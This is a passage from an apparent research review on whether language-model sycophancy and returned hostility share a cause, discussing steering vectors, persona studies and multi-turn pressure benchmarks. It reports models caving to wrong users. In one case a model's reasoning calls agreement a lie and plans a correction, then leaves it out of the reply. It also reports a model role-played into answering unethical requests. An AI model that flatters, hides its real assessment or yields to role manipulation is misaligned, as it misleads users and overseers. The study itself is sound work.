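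A direct test would compare "Are you sure?" with "Are you sure, you idiot?" and keep the length of the reply fixed. The two messages express about the same doubt, so a model that matches only the user's stance should have the same *k* for both. If the approval hypothesis is right, *k* should be higher after the insult, unless raters had rewarded models for standing firm. If the insult made the model noticeably ruder but no more likely to give way, that would suggest its tone and stance respond separately.

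### Does the model's role matter more than matching?

The Reddit chatbots played patient helpers, while the models in the parking disputes played angry motorists. The contrast between their results suggests that hostility depends heavily on the role a model is playing. In the formula, a role can change the default, the strength of matching (*a*), or both. A character with a default of −0.3 and *a* = 0 is rude to everybody, so a few rude lines in a quarrel can look like retaliation even when the model isn't matching the other speaker.

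Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, report an apparently large effect of role. They paired five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to debate Bangla insults in 3,110 dialogues of 16 turns each. The model they describe as the aggressor began de-escalation in 87% of dialogues, and the one they describe as the victim did so in 13%. They attribute the difference to training that makes an accused model concede and lets a victim prolong the dispute. If they are right, role matters far more than the other speaker's tone.

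But it is unclear whether the models had the roles of aggressor and victim. According to one appendix, each model was told that the other had directed the insult at it, which would make both of them victims. The prompt printed in another appendix mentions neither role, and tells the model to be an outspoken, strong-minded debater and to say what it has to say about the word.

The model described as the aggressor also spoke first, and that alone could produce the difference. Suppose both models are equally conciliatory, and each has a probability *h* of making peace on any turn if nobody has done so yet. The first speaker makes peace immediately with probability *h*. If neither does so in the first two turns, which happens with probability (1 − *h*)², they are back where they started. The probability *P* that the first speaker is the one to make peace is therefore

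P = h + (1 − h)² × P, which gives P = 1 / (2 − h)

With *h* = 0.85, *P* is 0.87, almost exactly the reported figure. Two identical models that usually make peace at the first opportunity would therefore produce the same split. It is plausible that the models make peace this readily, since the debates averaged only 1.04 on a 0-to-5 hostility scale and fewer than 1% remained unresolved. Swapping the roles while keeping the order of speakers fixed would show how much of the effect is due to role.

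The debates offer some evidence against simple matching. Models introduced 57 insults that had not been in their prompts, mainly in debates about mild slang, where hostility was low. For several severe slurs, every debate reached the top of the hostility scale, but Habib and colleagues say those debates turned into repetitive moralising or refusals, without any new insults. A model that matched hostility should have used more abusive language in the more hostile debates.

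*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about role. The researchers had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X, formerly Twitter, by replying to political posts that those users had answered during the 2024 US presidential election. They gave the model only the user's political leaning in one version, and the user's name, profile and 30 of their past posts in the other.

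Models given only the user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. Toxicity rose when they were given the user's past posts, and for Google's models it exceeded the human rate of about 5%. The models also tended to exaggerate. Nudo and colleagues ranked the toxicity of each reply against that of the 30 posts the model was given, and replies from Google's models were often at least as toxic as the most toxic post. A faithful imitator would write a reply that toxic only about once in 31 times, assuming no ties. Some of the excess could come from the setting, since people may be more aggressive when replying to a political post than in their other posts.

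The models answered the same posts in both versions of this experiment, so the other speaker was equally hostile in each. The models became more toxic because they had more information about the person they were imitating. Matching the other speaker can't explain that difference. A tendency to continue text can, because the 30 posts were part of the text, but then the model is taking on the voice it was asked to write in.

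This fits Blevins and colleagues' finding that models continue their own side of a conversation as well as responding to the other speaker. An assistant's earlier lines are usually polite, so continuing them could help it stay civil with a hostile user. The same habit makes a model abusive when it imitates an abusive person.

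## Do sycophancy and hostility share a direction inside the model?

A chatbot's replies alone can't show whether its flattery and its hostility have the same source. Researchers can get better evidence by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and seeing which behaviours change together. If one change made a model both more sycophantic with friendly users and more hostile with hostile ones, that would be strong evidence for the matching hypothesis. Experiments have instead found that strengthening positive emotions makes models more sycophantic, while weakening them sometimes makes models harsher.

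### How a steering vector works

At each layer of its network, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). To make a steering vector for sycophancy, researchers collect sycophantic and honest answers to the same questions, run both sets through the model and record the numbers at one layer. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

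v = average with the trait − average without it

Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction mostly cancels the topic and leaves whatever distinguishes sycophantic answers from honest ones. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative α less so, without retraining. If α is too large, the model produces nonsense.

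A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the extraction of these vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. A model answers questions under instructions that encourage the trait and again under instructions that suppress it. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only those that clearly show the intended behaviour. They then average the first model's activations for each set of answers and subtract the average for the suppressed trait from the average for the encouraged one.

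Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Here u · v means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Two traits can share a cause even if their vectors have a similarity near zero. Suppose a tiny model has only three activations, and its sycophancy vector is (3, 0, −4) and its rudeness vector is (4, 0, 3). Their similarity is zero because 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 − 4 × 3 = 0. But if a later part of the model responds only to the first activation, both vectors will activate it. The two traits could also share an earlier cause, such as a component that processes the user's message and affects both directions.

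Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how well the similarity between two steering vectors predicts side effects. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models and measured the effect of each on the other six. Repeating this at seven depths in each model gave 1,176 measurements. Vectors that pointed in similar directions were somewhat more likely to push behaviours the same way (correlation 0.29), but the size of the similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect (correlation 0.04). A similarity near zero is therefore poor evidence that steering one behaviour will leave another unchanged.

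*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that adding a vector can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that vector to produce the behaviour. For example, if adding a "happy" vector causes a model to flatter people, the model may still flatter them for some other reason when nobody is steering it.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

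In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. These vectors represent emotion concepts and don't imply that Claude feels anything.

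The vectors differed mainly in whether the emotion was positive or negative, which accounted for 26% of the variation. A second dimension, accounting for 15%, roughly separated intense emotions from calm ones. The two dimensions correlated with people's ratings of the same emotions at 0.81 and 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler language programs might organise emotion words in the same way, so it may offer little support for the warmth-scale hypothesis. These results describe how Claude represents emotions but don't establish whether those representations cause its flattery or hostility.

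A more relevant experiment compared the emotion in a user's message with the emotion in Claude's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages and measured how active the emotion vectors were at the end of each message and just before Claude began to reply. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.11. The "loving" vector also became substantially more active by the second point in every case, whether the user was nervous about AI, bored by a report or annoyed with Claude. This would not happen if Claude simply carried over the user's emotion.

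However, the researchers had chosen messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. For example, one user cheerfully announced that he had put his entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and Claude said it was concerned. A low correlation on such messages shows that Claude can avoid matching a user's mood when it has a good reason to, but it may match more in ordinary conversations.

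Another result from the same eight messages suggests more matching. Emotions at the end of the user's message predicted those in the reply with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.87 for emotions just before the reply. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.11. If all three correlations came from the same readings, 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to about 0.59, so the reported value would be the highest possible. The 0.11 may come from a different selection of emotions. The 0.59 could reflect matching, or simply that messages and replies about being fired both involve sad subjects.

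None of the eight users was abusive. The closest complained that Claude's last response had been "completely unhelpful", although the conversation contained no earlier response. Claude thanked the user for being direct and said they were right to call it out if its response had fallen short. It went along with the complaint without copying the user's irritation, as the approval hypothesis predicts. But one mild complaint is weak evidence about how Claude responds to abuse.

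### Does warmth explain both behaviours?

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with its emotion vectors. Steering towards positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm made Claude more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher, according to *The Geometry of Yes*, a blog post that tried to reproduce their findings in other models.

The formula from the start helps show why this looks more like a warmth scale than matching. A developer could change the earlier model, which has a default tone of 0.6 and a matching strength of *a* = 0.5, by either weakening its matching or making its default colder.

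| Change to the model | Tone with a friendly user (0.9) | Tone with a hostile user (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Weaker matching (*a* = 0.25) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Colder default (0.2) | 0.55 | −0.30 |

If sycophancy and hostility both came from matching the user, a change that reduced one should also reduce the other, because weaker matching makes the model less effusive with a friendly user and kinder to a hostile one. But suppressing positive emotions in Claude reduced sycophancy and increased harshness. This is more like the effect of a colder default, which makes the model less pleasant to both users.

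The steering experiment is good evidence that warmth can affect both behaviours, but much weaker evidence against matching. Steering adds the same vector whoever the user is, so by design it resembles a change to the model's default. The experiment could easily miss a separate tendency to match the user, because it wasn't designed to change that tendency. The warmth scale can explain why a model answers abuse with abuse only if the user's hostility makes the model colder, but in Claude, the "loving" vector became more active even after the complaint.

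*The Geometry of Yes* tested whether the trade-off appears in two other models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. It used 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and similar claims. A judge model labelled the stance and tone of each reply separately, because otherwise it might count any friendly reply as sycophantic.

Steering toward a combination of happy, loving and proud made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Steering strongly in the opposite direction made Qwen harsher and less sycophantic, but Gemma never became harsh. This difference may not mean much, because the main test steered Qwen with strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 but Gemma only from −0.2 to 0.2, since Gemma was unstable beyond that range. Qwen became harsh only at strongly negative strengths, so Gemma might have done the same if it had remained coherent.

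The post also argues that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy. It tests this with a vector made from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Steering with this vector raised sycophancy from about 20% to about 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma. But the vector was similar to the one for positive emotion, and it no longer raised sycophancy once the part they shared was removed. The positive-emotion vector still raised sycophancy after its approval-seeking part was removed.

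This asymmetry suggests that positive emotion has an effect of its own. The post also describes the remaining approval-seeking vector as lowering sycophancy, but in Qwen the rate fell only from a baseline of about 20% to about 18%. With 100 prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

The result is also weaker evidence against the approval hypothesis than the post suggests. That hypothesis is about which replies training rewarded, and it doesn't require the model to represent itself as seeking approval. If raters preferred cheerful replies that agreed with them, training could have linked cheerfulness to agreement without giving the model a goal of seeking approval. The post's leading explanation is similar.

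In Qwen, replies stayed warm as the remaining approval-seeking vector grew stronger, but sycophancy did not increase. This suggests that a model can become kinder without agreeing more, which conflicts with a simple warmth scale.

### Intensity may matter more than pleasantness

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates two aspects of emotion that a "happy" vector combines. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense it is. Joy and anger are both intense but have opposite valence. Sun and colleagues found one direction for valence and another for arousal in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often steering along them made the model choose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion.

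| Change in Llama 3.1 8B | Political questions | Questions about language research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 97% |
| Less intense | 61% | 84% |
| More intense | 84% | Little room to rise |
| Less pleasant | 47% | 91% |
| More pleasant | Not consistent across tests | 85% |

Raising the model's intensity generally increased sycophancy, and lowering it reduced sycophancy. Pleasantness had less consistent effects. Making the model less pleasant caused the largest fall in sycophancy on political questions, as the warmth scale predicts. But on the questions about language research, making the model more pleasant reduced sycophancy more than making it less pleasant did. The fall to 47% may only mean that the model was choosing between the two answers at random, which would make it agree with the user about half the time.

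These results suggest another possible link between sycophancy and hostility, which is emotional intensity. If intense emotion makes a model gush over friendly users and snap at hostile ones, calming it down could reduce both. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that post-training made the concepts "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and "gloomy" and "reflective" more active. But Sun and colleagues didn't measure hostility, so the link through intensity is only a conjecture. It also differs from matching, since an intense model could be intense with everyone.

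Steering arousal affected refusals as well as emotional behaviour. Lowering it in Llama raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 8% to 86%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is partly because words such as "can't" and "sorry" lie in different parts of the emotional space from words such as "yes" and "here". Steering changes the probability of these words, and the opening word can determine whether the model refuses or complies. Their evidence for this comes from refusals, and the explanation applies less easily to their sycophancy tests, where the model only had to choose an answer. Still, it suggests that a vector can change a behaviour for superficial reasons, such as making certain words more likely.

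### Can one kind of sycophancy change without another?

One vector can also affect two behaviours that have different mechanisms. If half the examples used to make a "sycophancy" vector contain agreement and half contain praise, the average will include some of each, so the vector may increase both behaviours even if the model produces them separately. A broad positive-emotion vector could similarly increase agreement through one mechanism and reduce harshness through another.

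In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made separate vectors for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. The claims included sums and facts about cities. To avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

In one Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the vectors for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99. Their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat. The model seems to represent agreement in general at first, then distinguish correct from incorrect agreement. The vector for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement vectors throughout.

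The low similarity for praise partly reflects the experiment's design, because Vennemeyer and colleagues added compliments regardless of whether the answer was correct. The steering results are more informative. In the Qwen model, steering toward false agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

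If agreement and praise can be separated, a single mechanism for agreement and insults seems less likely. But steering late in the process could separate the responses even if they share an earlier step, such as one that detects the user's tone and opinion together.

### Agreeable characters and sceptical roles

Another way to study warmth is to change the character a model plays. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* tested thirteen models with 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The models rated each character's agreeableness with a 40-item questionnaire, then responded in character to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. It was negative in three models, most strongly in GPT-OSS 20B, at −0.48, but that model's characters barely differed in how often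 they agreed.

These correlations fit the warmth-scale hypothesis well, but the models' default behaviour fits it less well. Llama's average sycophancy score was 0.36 without a character and 0.05 with one, and 273 of the 275 characters were less sycophantic than the default assistant. In all nine models where agreeableness predicted sycophancy, the average character was less sycophantic than the default. The assistant's sycophancy therefore seems to have some source besides general agreeableness. Training on human preferences is an obvious candidate, because it shapes the assistant's behaviour more directly than a made-up character's. But the characters also had their own jobs and personalities, which could have given them reasons to disagree.

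*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used role vectors instead of written characters. The vectors came from a library that other researchers had released with their work on the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with a model's usual assistant character. The study compared the vectors for sceptic, judge and devil's advocate with one made from examples of sycophancy. It tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on philosophy questions that included the user's opinion.

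On average, the three critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the dedicated vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, measured by the log-odds that the model would favour the user's answer over the alternative. The results differ when measured by the change in how often the model actually agreed.

| Change in agreement with the user (percentage points) | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
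| Dedicated sycophancy vector | −8.9 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |

By this measure, the roles worked slightly better than the dedicated vector in Gemma but only about 62% as well in Qwen. The judge role made Qwen less likely to agree, but often not by enough to change its answer. Random vectors lowered Qwen's log odds more than a third as much as the critical roles did, so part of the roles' effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

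The role vectors' similarities to the dedicated vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value, which again shows that similarity is a poor guide to a vector's effects. In Gemma, the judge vector was also more similar to the peacekeeper vector (0.65) than to the sceptic or devil's advocate vectors. Yet the judge vector made Gemma clearly less sycophantic, while the peacekeeper vector made almost no difference.

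If sycophancy rises with warmth, steering a model toward the conformist roles (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator) should make it agree more. In Gemma, the three roles raised agreement by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, while random vectors of the strength used for the peacekeeper and pacifist raised it by an average of 3.0 points. Gemma agreed with users only about 60% of the time before steering, so there was ample room for an increase. The Qwen results are less informative because Qwen already agreed 84% of the time, and steering it toward the pacifist made it repeat itself endlessly.

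Peacekeepers and sceptics could differ in how willing they are to challenge a claim, regardless of how warm they are. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen toward the sceptic and told it that water was a chemical element, it replied that it "must respectfully disagree". The steering made this reply firmer but not rude. But the study didn't measure hostility or test the roles on abusive users, so it doesn't show whether a sceptical model is more likely to insult someone.

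A preliminary comparison of personality vectors also gives little support to the warmth scale. In several small Llama and Qwen models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) compared a vector for sycophancy with vectors for the six traits in the HEXACO personality model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion.

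HEXACO's agreeableness trait covers how people respond to mistreatment. Low scorers hold grudges and anger easily, while high scorers forgive and keep their temper. If sycophancy and returned hostility were opposite ends of one scale, we might expect the sycophancy vector to be closest to agreeableness. Extraversion includes enthusiasm and energy, so the result fits better with Sun and colleagues' finding about intensity.

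It is too early to put much weight on this. Jain, Yost and Abdullah compared the directions of the vectors but didn't test their effects on behaviour. The sycophancy vector was also notably similar to the one for honesty-humility, although HEXACO describes people who score low on that trait as flattering others to get what they want. The researchers suggest that the trait's modesty component could explain this, but the similarity could also mean that the vectors partly reflect how the examples were worded.

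### Do rudeness and sycophancy change at the same stage of training?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. They made vectors for four traits, including "sycophantic" and "impolite" (responding in a rude or hostile tone). Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still change the finished assistant's behaviour, so later training evidently didn't create these traits from nothing.

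The two traits responded differently to later training. Instruction tuning weakened the effect of the impolite vector but strengthened that of the sycophantic one, which weakened only at preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning weakened impoliteness because its example answers are polite. This makes sense, and it would also explain why the same examples did not weaken sycophancy, since an answer can be polite while agreeing with a mistake.

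The difference in timing is some of the best evidence for separate causes, because it comes from one model and one training process. But it concerns how strongly each vector could change the model, not how often the unsteered model was rude or sycophantic. Suppose a model scores 20 for sycophancy normally and 60 when steered, so the vector adds 40 points. If preference training raises the normal score to 45 and the steered score to 65, the vector adds only 20 points, although the model has become more sycophantic. So the weaker steering effect at preference training doesn't contradict the evidence that such training can encourage sycophancy.

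The evaluation also used neutral prompts, so the impolite vector measures a tendency to be rude to anyone. A model could lose that tendency and still answer insults with insults. In the formula, instruction tuning may have made the default tone harder to lower while leaving *a* unchanged. Testing this would require giving the model hostile messages at each stage of training.

A second model, Apertus-8B, showed less suppression of the vectors after training, so the strength of the pattern may depend on how developers train a model. During OLMo-3's pretraining, the impolite vector changed in parallel with a vector for "evil", while the sycophantic vector changed little. That would be surprising if politeness and sycophancy lay on one scale, although the comparison relies on a two-dimensional map of vectors with thousands of dimensions.

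### A vector for matching itself

All of these vectors represent traits or emotions, such as being happy, impolite or sceptical. A direct test of the matching hypothesis needs a vector for matching the user, whatever the user is like. Researchers could make one by writing two replies to each message, one that matches the user's tone and one that doesn't.

The messages would have to include equal numbers of friendly and hostile users. With a friendly user, the matching reply is warm and the other is cold, so the difference between them contains both warmth (W) and matching (M). With a hostile user, the matching reply is the cold one, so warmth counts the other way:

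friendly users: M + W

hostile users: M − W

average: M

If the difference in warmth is equally large in both cases, the average leaves only matching. A vector made only from friendly users would combine matching and warmth (M + W), so a researcher could easily mistake an effect of warmth for an effect of matching.

The replies should also take the same stance. If every user makes a false claim and every reply corrects it, the vector can't contain agreement just because the researchers put it into the examples. They could then add the vector to a model in new conversations and measure how often the model agrees with friendly users who are wrong and how often it insults hostile users. They should repeat the test with the vector subtracted.

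If the strong version of the matching hypothesis is right, adding the vector should increase both sycophancy and hostility, and subtracting it should reduce both. If the causes are separate, the vector might make the model ruder to hostile users without making it agree more with friendly ones. Under the warmth-scale hypothesis, the vector should have little effect on either behaviour, because the balanced examples cancel out warmth. The prediction about agreement is especially useful because the vector would come entirely from differences in tone, so a change in stance would be evidence that tone and stance are connected.

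Raj's study compared each steering vector with random vectors of the same length and with vectors made after randomly swapping the labels on the examples. These controls had almost no effect on average, while the real vectors changed the target behaviour by about 12 percentage points. A test of matching would need the same controls, particularly in a model like Qwen 3 32B, where random vectors can also change how strongly the model favours the user's answer.

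A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because the test could fail even if the model has a general tendency to match. Adding a constant vector most directly changes a model's default, whereas matching is about how much the reply depends on the user. The vector could change *a* only if later layers used that direction to set how much the user influences the reply. If they don't, researchers might do better to switch off the attention heads that carry information about tone from the user's message into the reply, much as Niu and colleagues did with the heads that copy irrelevant words. If that made the model less hostile to abusive users, researchers could check whether it also agreed less with friendly users who were wrong.

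## Do agreement and hostility grow together in long conversations?

If a single tendency to match the user causes both sycophancy and returned hostility, both should be easier to see in a long conversation. The model has more of the user's messages to match, so as the conversation continues it might agree more with a friendly user who is wrong and get ruder with an abusive one. In the formula, *a* would rise for both stance and tone.

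Suppose *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the model from the earlier examples, which has a default tone of 0.6 and a default stance of −0.8. Its tone with the friendly user rises from 0.66 to 0.75, a change nobody would notice. Its tone with the hostile user falls from 0.32 to −0.10, and its stance on a false claim moves from a correction (−0.44) to a hedge (0.10). A study of long conversations therefore needs hostile users to detect a change in tone, and users who make false claims to detect a change in stance.

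The matching hypothesis doesn't strictly require *a* to rise. Style matching seems to stay roughly level after the first reply, and a constant *a* could also explain the rising impoliteness in the parking disputes. But a shared cause would be harder to defend if only agreement or only hostility grew with exposure to a user.

### Two weeks of one person's chats

Jain and colleagues ran the most realistic test of exposure to one user. For two weeks, 38 American students used GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual chatbot, each in one continuous conversation. The average conversation had 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and asked the models new questions.

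The researchers measured agreement using ten disputes from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster, rewritten as short requests for advice. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. Five models answered the requests with no history, with a student's full conversation history, with a personality profile of at most 20 sentences drawn from that history, and with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length as the history.

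| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with synthetic text | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No clear change | No clear change | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

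The paper writes these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. A rise of 45 points takes Gemini from 30% to about 75%, whereas a relative rise of 45% would take it only to 44%. The way the regression is set up makes 45 points the estimate for participants who were neither men nor liberals. The average over all 38 participants is about 42 points.

Matching explains these results poorly. Claude hardly changed when given two weeks of a student's messages, but it became far more agreeable after reading a few-sentence profile of the same student. Students also rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had guessed their personalities, and more accurate guesses were not associated with more agreement. The profile came with an instruction to respond based on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the user's own messages.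 Giving the models a stranger's profile would have tested this.

The effect of the synthetic text is even harder to explain as matching, because the text contained no real user. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports Jain's suggestion that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. Length did disrupt Llama, which produced gibberish after 55% of the synthetic texts, and the researchers dropped those cases. The models may also have been continuing the assistant's side of the conversations, which ChatGPT had generated. An assistant that has just complied with dozens of requests may be more likely to go along with the next one. Neither idea explains why GPT 5.1 became less agreeable.

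The second outcome looks much more like matching the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained a possible policy on each of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Adding the history made no clear difference overall, but ratings were higher when the model could infer the student's politics. When the student called the model's guess about their politics "very accurate", ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model made no guess.

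The same students judged both the guesses and the explanations, which weakens this result. A student who rates generously would give high marks to both, and the regression doesn't adjust for that. But the change in each student's ratings when the history was added also supports the result, so generosity probably doesn't fully explain it. The approval hypothesis predicts the result too, since a model has to infer a user's opinion before it can please them by stating it.

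Jain and colleagues did not test whether the models took on the students' tone, and name this as a subject for future work.

### Arguing with a model for 25 turns

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is confidently wrong and puzzled that anyone disagrees. The simulated user made a new one-sentence argument each turn, for up to 25 turns, and a judge scored how firmly the other model held to the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, or "collapse", meant the model asserted the user's claim as true. Each model was tested in 200 conversations, half about false beliefs and half about stereotypes.

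| Collapsed by | False belief, turn 5 | False belief, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

(Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and the figures for false beliefs include the 2–8% of cases in which a model never gave the correct answer.)

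These rates are alarming, but they don't show that models become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on, because cumulative rates can't fall. A model with the same small chance of giving way on every turn would produce a similar table. A better measure is the share of remaining conversations in which the model gives way during each five-turn period. After turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra still held the correct position on 75 false beliefs. It gave way on 27% of these in the next five turns, 15% of the remainder in the five after that, and 17% of those left in the last five. The risk fell, perhaps because the model gave up its least certain answers first. Only Gemini became clearly more likely to give way after turn 5, doing so in 42 of its 49 remaining conversations within five turns.

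Where Tang and colleagues could read the models' written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly said that they detect metal, and didn't give in until turn 12. It then wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. A tendency to repeat whatever is in the context wouldn't produce reasoning like this, but a wish to placate the user might, which is how Tang and colleagues interpret it.

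Emotional appeals were the tactic most strongly associated with weakening, which followed 44.3% of them. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have made emotional appeals when the model was already starting to weaken.

An earlier benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), put 17 models through five turns of pressure. It found that alignment tuning made models more sycophantic, while larger size and reasoning training made them more resistant. SPINE doesn't confirm the benefit of reasoning. It tested two versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. The reasoning version collapsed about as often as the ordinary instruction-tuned version on false beliefs (88% vs. 90%) and more often on stereotypes (62% vs. 44%).

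*FIGS* (2026) criticises the earlier benchmark for counting every change of position as a failure without ever giving the model a good reason to change. A model that never changed its position would get a perfect score. *FIGS* also objects that judging each reply separately misses cases where the model gradually accommodates the user without changing sides. SPINE's graded scores partly address the second problem, but the user in SPINE is also always wrong.

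### Hostility over several turns

No published study appears to have scored both agreement and returned hostility in the same long conversations. SPINE's user is never abusive, and its judge doesn't score tone. Among studies of abuse, the tests by Guey and colleagues come closest, but they score neither agreement nor insults.

Those tests do show that models' reactions to abuse can come late. Across eight models, no reply in the first three turns ended the conversation permanently, but 4 of 384 did at turn 4 and 62 of 384 did at turn 5. But the user's messages got nastier every turn, so the models may have been reacting to the latest message rather than to the accumulated abuse.

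Two models appear in both studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to give in to a mistaken user and also the most likely to end a conversation with an abusive one, ending 24 of 48 such conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 of 48. The same pattern in other models would suggest a link between agreeing and reacting to hostility, but two models can't establish a correlation. Ending a conversation is also very different from insulting someone, and Gemini's closing messages were typically short and didn't mention the user's tone.

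Even if someone scored both behaviours in real conversations, the results would be hard to interpret because the model's replies also affect the user. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostility toward the chatbot. Insults and threats accumulated over a session, whereas attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules were most common in the opening message. For 20 of the 23 models examined, users were more likely to be hostile just after the chatbot had apologised.

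The apologies may have annoyed people, or a mistake by the model may have led to both the apology and the anger. Zeng and colleagues also found that the models that apologised most received less hostility overall, and their word-based detector was often wrong about insults. But the pattern shows how long conversations could mislead researchers. In a conversation that is going badly, a model might apologise more and more while the user gets angrier. If it also matched a little of that anger, its sycophancy and hostility would rise together without any change in its tendency towards either.

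### When a model leaves its usual character

Agreement and hostility could also increase together without any tendency to match the user. Developers train a chatbot to play a helpful assistant who is polite and reasonably honest. If the model stops playing that character, it may lose whatever was limiting both its flattery and its hostility.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three open models that tracks how far a model is from the assistant character. This axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers questions as itself and when it plays 275 other characters. Evaluators and analysts lie near the assistant's end of the axis, while mystics and tricksters lie far from it. A similar analysis of traits put "calm" and "methodical" near the assistant, and "flippant" and "bitter" at the opposite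 end.

Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by using other language models to simulate users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, particularly when users described painful feelings or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

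Length alone does not explain the drift. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, and Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message and much less on its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B answered unethical requests after the user told it to play a broker of insider information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back toward the assistant, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. It would be odd for a few practical questions to undo so much of the user's influence if that influence grew steadily with exposure.

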